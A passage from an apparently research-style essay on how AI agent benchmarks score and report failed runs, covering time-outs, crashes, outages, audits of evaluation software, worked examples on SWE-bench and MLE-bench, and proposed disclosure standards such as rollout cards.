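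Success rates follow a different pattern from the rates at which runs end properly. DeepSeek almost always finished the software repairs properly, but its best success rate was 36%, compared with 63% for MiniMax M3 in OpenCode. On a benchmark with very long inputs, framework accounted for 67% of the variation in average success, model for 9%, and the pairing of the two for the rest. On a customer-service benchmark, at least 98% of runs ended properly for every combination of model and framework, yet success rates ranged from 23% to 51%.

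An abnormal ending is also poor evidence that the work is bad. In 25 of the 2,880 software-repair runs, the agent fixed the problem but the run ended abnormally. The mismatch between how runs end and how good their work is was much larger on a benchmark of office work spanning several simulated days. Kimi ended all 400 of its runs normally in Codex CLI and scored 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents it ended only 53% normally and scored 59, and almost a third of that score came from runs that ended abnormally. Researchers should therefore score any usable output a run leaves, as Liu and colleagues do after a time-out, and record separately how the run ended.

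### A workable rule

Researchers can settle most cases by asking whether the same fault would have stopped a different agent at the same point. They should write down the answers before the first run:

| Cause | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model's code crashes or its file is malformed | Count a failure |
| The framework misreads the model or ends the session | Count a failure for that model and framework together |
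| The run exceeds a fixed limit on time or memory | Score any usable output, and otherwise count a failure |
| The provider's service is down, or the machine fails | Continue or repeat the run, and keep the result |
| The provider's safety filter refuses | Count a failure, and also report the score with the provider's usual fallback |
| The scorer is faulty | Repair it and regrade every agent, or drop the task for every agent |

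The benchmark should also limit the number of repeats. If a run still has no result after, say, three tries, the researchers should report the success rate both with the run counted as a failure and with it left out. Someone who can't see the scores should decide which failures to excuse, especially when a company is testing its own agent.

This rule has two weaknesses. First, it depends on logs that identify the cause, but an error can appear in one part of the system and start in another, as the rejected requests in Singularity-Bench show. Second, even an outage is partly a test of the agent, because a framework that retries for an hour will survive an outage that stops a framework with three quick retries.

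Repeating interrupted runs also favors short ones. If the service has a 5% chance of failing in any hour, it will interrupt 46% of 12-hour runs and 10% of two-hour runs. Suppose an agent plans a 12-hour run half the time and a two-hour run otherwise. After the researchers repeat every interrupted run, 37% of the results come from 12-hour runs. If the longer runs produce better models, the agent's average will be too low. Continuing an interrupted run avoids this bias, but only if the framework can restore the session and the agent gets no extra working time.

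If one provider's service fails twice as often as another's, repeating the runs interrupted by outages hides a difference that users will notice. A table showing the number of excused runs for each agent, broken down by cause, would let users count those runs as failures.

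## Do published scores show how many runs failed?

Published scores usually don't show how many runs failed. For *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) read the code of 50 widely used projects for training and testing language models. They found none that shows the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside its main score. Some of the software records a failure as a zero, some leaves it out of the average, and some never writes it to the results file. The audit is good evidence that these practices are common, but there is much less evidence about how far they change published results. Masters and colleagues isolated the effect in only one case, where it changed the gap between two agents by 2.3 percentage points.

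### An audit of 50 projects

Masters and colleagues chose projects by hand from several categories, including software-engineering benchmarks, training frameworks, general evaluation tools and tests of web-browsing agents. Each project had to meet three conditions:

- Someone had updated the code within the past 12 months.
- The project produced a number that a paper might cite, such as a benchmark score, a training metric or a leaderboard rank.
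- The project contained its own code for combining results.

They left out the agent framework OpenHands, for example, because its evaluation code is in a separate repository. Popularity was not a condition, and the projects range from about 150 stars on GitHub to more than 40,000. In April 2026 they fixed on one version of each project and recorded the lines of code behind every finding, so that anyone can check them. They then scored each project from 0 to 3:

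| Score | What the project does with failures | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports all of them beside the results | 0 |
| 1 | Logs them, but leaves them out of the average and gives no count by type | 9 |
| 2 | Drops or alters them in a way that readers can't detect from the published results | 31 |
| 3 | Lets them change the main score itself | 11 |

The entries add up to 51 because simple-evals, OpenAI's collection of tests, appears twice. Two of its parts handle failures differently and received different scores.

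Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, scored 1, one of the better results. By default it reports an error when a run fails. Many users switch this off so that one crash doesn't stop a long evaluation, and Inspect then gives no count of failures by type. The institute also maintains its own Inspect version of MLE-bench, the benchmark by Chan and colleagues, so two scores labelled "MLE-bench" may come from software that treats crashes differently.

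Masters and colleagues picked the audit's 50 projects by hand, so the result doesn't estimate how common the problem is across all agent research, and they don't claim it does. Fifteen of the 50 are frameworks for training models, and only two, MLE-bench and MLAgentBench, are benchmarks of machine-learning engineering. The audit shows what the software would do with a failure, but not how often failures happen. It also covers code and not papers, so MLE-bench's score of 2 doesn't reflect that Chan and colleagues printed the share of runs with a valid submission beside the medal rate in their original paper.

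### Three ways to lose a failure

Suppose an agent makes ten runs on a task with two equally common classes. Seven runs produce models with an average accuracy of 0.80, and three produce nothing. The success rate is 70%, and the penalized score is 0.71 if each failed run is given the null predictor's accuracy of 0.50.

Software that turns errors into zeros would report 0.56, the same score it would report for an agent that delivered ten models with an average accuracy of 0.56. A reader can't tell which zeros came from errors, and so can't replace them with 0.50. The zero also may not be the agent's fault. In verifiers, a training library from the company PrimeIntellect, a run receives a reward of zero if the scoring function crashes.

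In training, a false zero also affects the other runs. Many methods compare each run's reward with the average of a small group, then make the model more likely to repeat runs that score above that average. Suppose three runs earn 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and a fourth is recorded as 0 because the scorer crashed. The three real rewards average 0.7, so training on them alone would discourage the 0.6 run. The false zero lowers the average to 0.525, so training reinforces that run instead.

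Other software averages only the runs that reached the scoring step. In the ten-run example it would report 0.80, the score on valid runs, without labelling it as such. Masters and colleagues found this in WebArena, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, which logs an error, moves on to the next task and divides by the number of scores collected. AgentBoard, another agent benchmark, writes time-outs to a separate error file and leaves them out of its list of scores. Someone with the logs could still work out that three of the ten runs failed.

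That is harder if unfinished runs are missing from the results file. The file in the example would have seven entries, all valid, so a reader would calculate a success rate of 100%. SWE-agent, a framework for repairing software, removes a task from its file of answers if the run crashes or exceeds its cost limit. A grader with the full task list can count the missing tasks as failures, but one that divides by the number of answers it receives will leave them out of the score.

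The same event can therefore lead to three different scores. Masters and colleagues compared how four projects that use the SWE-bench software-repair tasks would handle a single time-out in the test environment. Suppose an agent has solved 40 of the other 99 tasks. SWE-bench's own grader would count the time-out as a failure and report 40.0%. The verifiers library would retry the task and might report 41.0%. SWE-agent and a smaller version of it, mini-swe-agent, would drop the task and report 40.4%. One time-out hardly matters, but the differences grow if an agent often runs out of time.

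A benchmark can even count a failed run as a success. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty replies on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark marks these as passed if the booking database has not changed, so an agent that never replies would pass all of them.

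### What happens in MLE-bench and MLAgentBench

Chan and colleagues recommend at least three repetitions of MLE-bench. In the version that Masters and colleagues examined, the code that combines the results drops a whole repetition if some of its tasks have no grading report. The pad_missing option gives those tasks failing scores instead, but it is off by default.

This problem affects only failed runs that have no grading report, for example because the machine stopped before anyone graded them. A run that ends without a submission can still have a report, which is how Chan and colleagues could count such runs in their paper.

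Suppose an agent is meant to attempt 75 tasks three times. It wins 45 medals in the first repetition and 42 in the second. The third stops after 50 tasks, with 24 medals. Dropping the incomplete repetition gives a medal rate of 58.0%, while padding it by counting the 25 unattempted tasks as failures gives 49.3%. The padded figure is right only if the agent caused the run to stop. If an outage caused it, the researchers should run the remaining 25 tasks instead.

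This situation is fairly common on the public MLE-bench leaderboard, which has entries up to February 2026. Five of its 26 entries have a note that incomplete repetitions were padded with failing scores. One of the five is Leeroo, whose published rate of valid submissions looked suspiciously low. According to its note, some of its results were missing, so the rate probably understates how often it delivered a valid file. R&D-Agent also had an oddly low rate of valid submissions, but it has no such note, so its rate remains unexplained.

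The note doesn't give the number of padded results or the reason they were missing. The leaderboard shows only medal rates for easy, medium, hard and all tasks, with no column for valid submissions. But every entry comes with its grading reports, so a reader can count the valid submissions by processing those files.

MLAgentBench handles crashes at an earlier stage. When the agent's program crashes, the software turns the crash into a text message labelled "EnvError", which the agent can use to repair its code. If nobody counts these messages, the results won't show whether a low score came from a weak model or from a program that never worked. Masters and colleagues don't give an example of an MLAgentBench score that changed as a result.

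### How much do hidden failures change a score?

Masters and colleagues measured how missing submissions affect the comparison between two systems that repair software, SWE-agent and Agentless. Both used the same version of GPT-4o on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted nothing on 50 tasks and Agentless on four. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing submissions count as failures, and by 13.3 if they are left out. These gaps are consistent with 116 solved tasks for SWE-agent and 194 for Agentless, which give the rates below.

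| | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks without a submission | 50 | 4 | |
| Success rate on all 500 tasks | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Success rate on tasks with a submission | 25.8% | 39.1% | 13.3 points |

Leaving out tasks with no submission raises SWE-agent's rate by 2.6 points and Agentless's by only 0.3. About 15% of the gap therefore comes from SWE-agent's missing submissions, and the rest comes from Agentless solving a larger share of the tasks on which it submitted something. Agentless stays ahead either way, but leaving out these tasks could reverse the order of two systems only a point or two apart.

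Masters and colleagues also report a much larger change for MLE-bench, where the pass rate drops from 34.2% to 13.3% because the first figure counts submissions that beat the median human entry and the second counts only gold medals. A failed run misses both thresholds, so it doesn't contribute to the drop. Another large change, of 16.9 points on τ-bench, comes from a different method of deciding whether the agent completed the task. Their results show that reporting rules can change scores a great deal, but only one comparison concerns failed runs, and its effect is modest.

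A success rate alone can also make an agent look worse than it is, because it doesn't show which failures may have come from the test setup. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to search 1,634 records of agent runs on three benchmarks. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a software package it couldn't import. The obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure, since agents often recover from such problems.

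### What the proposed standards would reveal

The most thorough proposal is the rollout card, named after a common term for a single run. A card preserves the full record of each run, including the task, the agent's actions and their results, the files it produced, the timing and how the run ended. It also lists every rule used to turn the records into a score. For each rule, a "drops manifest" lists the runs and data that the calculation left out. With a card for AIDE's runs, a reader could count the failures, sort them by cause and recalculate the average using any score they chose for a failed run.

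*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) proposes that researchers fill in a short file about the benchmark version, agent framework, model settings, cost and failures. The file has separate counts for refusals, endless loops, tool errors, environment errors, time-outs and wrong final results.

These counts would show why an agent failed, but not always how the failures affected the score. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a reader can add the successes to the failures and check that the total matches the number of tasks. When scores vary continuously, as they do for most trained models, the reader also needs the score on valid runs and the score assigned to a failed run. The template has no fields for these two scores or for repeated runs.

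Moghadasi and Ghaderi used their scheme to score eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks. Only the paper on AgentBench, a set of eight test environments, received full marks for how it reported failures. Three papers received half marks and four received none. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some of the marks are debatable. For example, MLE-bench received no marks, but the scorer could not open the full paper and relied on its abstract and the project's documentation. The full paper gives the rates of missing and invalid submissions, which might have earned it half marks.

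The AgentBench paper has a table that sorts runs into completed ones and four kinds of failure, including invalid formats and exceeded limits. But Masters and colleagues found that the project's current code calculates accuracy only from runs without an error. Anyone who publishes an accuracy score from that code would leave out failures that the paper counts, so the paper and the software need separate checks.

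The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from Zhu and colleagues, would reveal the least about failed runs. Its 13 reporting items cover open code, statistical significance, guidance on interpreting results and comparison with simple baselines, but none requires the number of failed runs. MLE-bench meets 12 of the 13. The item it misses, reporting a trivial agent's score, is still useful here. For a prediction task, that agent could be the null predictor, whose score readers need if they want to assign scores to failed runs themselves. A separate item requires the software to detect interruptions in outside services and stop the evaluation, which would prevent some outages from being mistaken for agent failures.

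### Cost, privacy and selective reporting

Storage is a weak reason for not publishing a list of failures. Full records can be large, and one of the 21 existing public datasets that Masters and colleagues converted into cards, covering teams of agents working together, needs about 4 megabytes per run. But their MLE-bench dataset holds the results of 14,466 runs in 30 megabytes, or about 2 kilobytes each, because it has submissions and grades but no step-by-step record. Recreating lost records usually costs more than keeping them. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, and they estimated that testing one expensive model on a single web-browsing benchmark would cost another $20,000.

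Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing complete records, which can contain personal data, licensed datasets or a company's private instructions to its agent. A card can omit such material and include the reason. A short list of results avoids most of the problem, and developers seem willing to publish one. All 26 entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard include grading reports, but only 14 include source code.

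None of these schemes stops developers from choosing the metric that suits them, as Masters and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could also delete a failed run before creating the record, though this is harder to hide if the benchmark fixes the number of runs in advance. If it requires three runs on each of 75 tasks, there must be 225 results, and a reader will notice if there are only 219. But readers can't tell whether someone repeated a failed run and kept the better result, unless the benchmark's organisers launch the runs themselves.

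Researchers have adopted parts of these ideas but have not yet settled on a common standard. Masters and colleagues made their 21 cards from other people's data, which shows that the format works but not that others will use it. Kapoor and colleagues publish the logs of all their runs. Among the benchmarks in earlier sections, Accelerate Bench publishes even the runs that its researchers replaced, and the 2026 *Agentomics* paper reports the share of runs with predictions beside each score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide additions of about 30 lines each that make two existing open-source tools write their disclosure file automatically. This may improve reporting more than any appeal to researchers, since they can report a count without extra effort if the software prints it by default.

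### A minimal results table

Most of what a reader needs fits in one small table. In the invented example below, two agents each make three runs on 40 tasks, and scores are normalized so that the null predictor gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1.

| | Agent L | Agent M |
|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | 120 | 120 |
| Runs started | 127 | 121 |
| Runs interrupted by an outage and repeated | 7 | 1 |
| Valid runs | 102 | 117 |
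| Failed: code crashed | 6 | 1 |
| Failed: exceeded time or memory limit | 7 | 2 |
| Failed: missing or malformed file | 4 | 0 |
| Failed: provider refused | 1 | 0 |
| Planned runs with no recorded result | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| Score on valid runs | 0.560 | 0.510 |
| Value entered for a failed run | 0 | 0 |
| Penalized score | 0.476 | 0.497 |

Readers can check that no run is missing, because the valid runs, the failures and the runs with no recorded result must add up to 120. They can also see that L leads on valid runs but no longer leads when the score includes its failures.

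Readers who disagree with scoring failed runs as 0 can try another value. L's penalized score is 0.476 plus 15% of the value given to a failed run, and M's is 0.497 plus 2.5% of it, so L moves ahead if that value is more than 0.17. Readers who think outages should count as failures can divide the valid runs by all the runs started, which lowers L's success rate to 80.3% and M's to 96.7%. The rows for each cause show that four of L's failures were only problems with the output file.

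The table can't show whether L fails mainly on the hard tasks. To show that, researchers would need to publish a file with one line for each run started, which for L would be 127 lines. Each line would give the task, the repetition, the score or cause of failure, and whether the run was later repeated.
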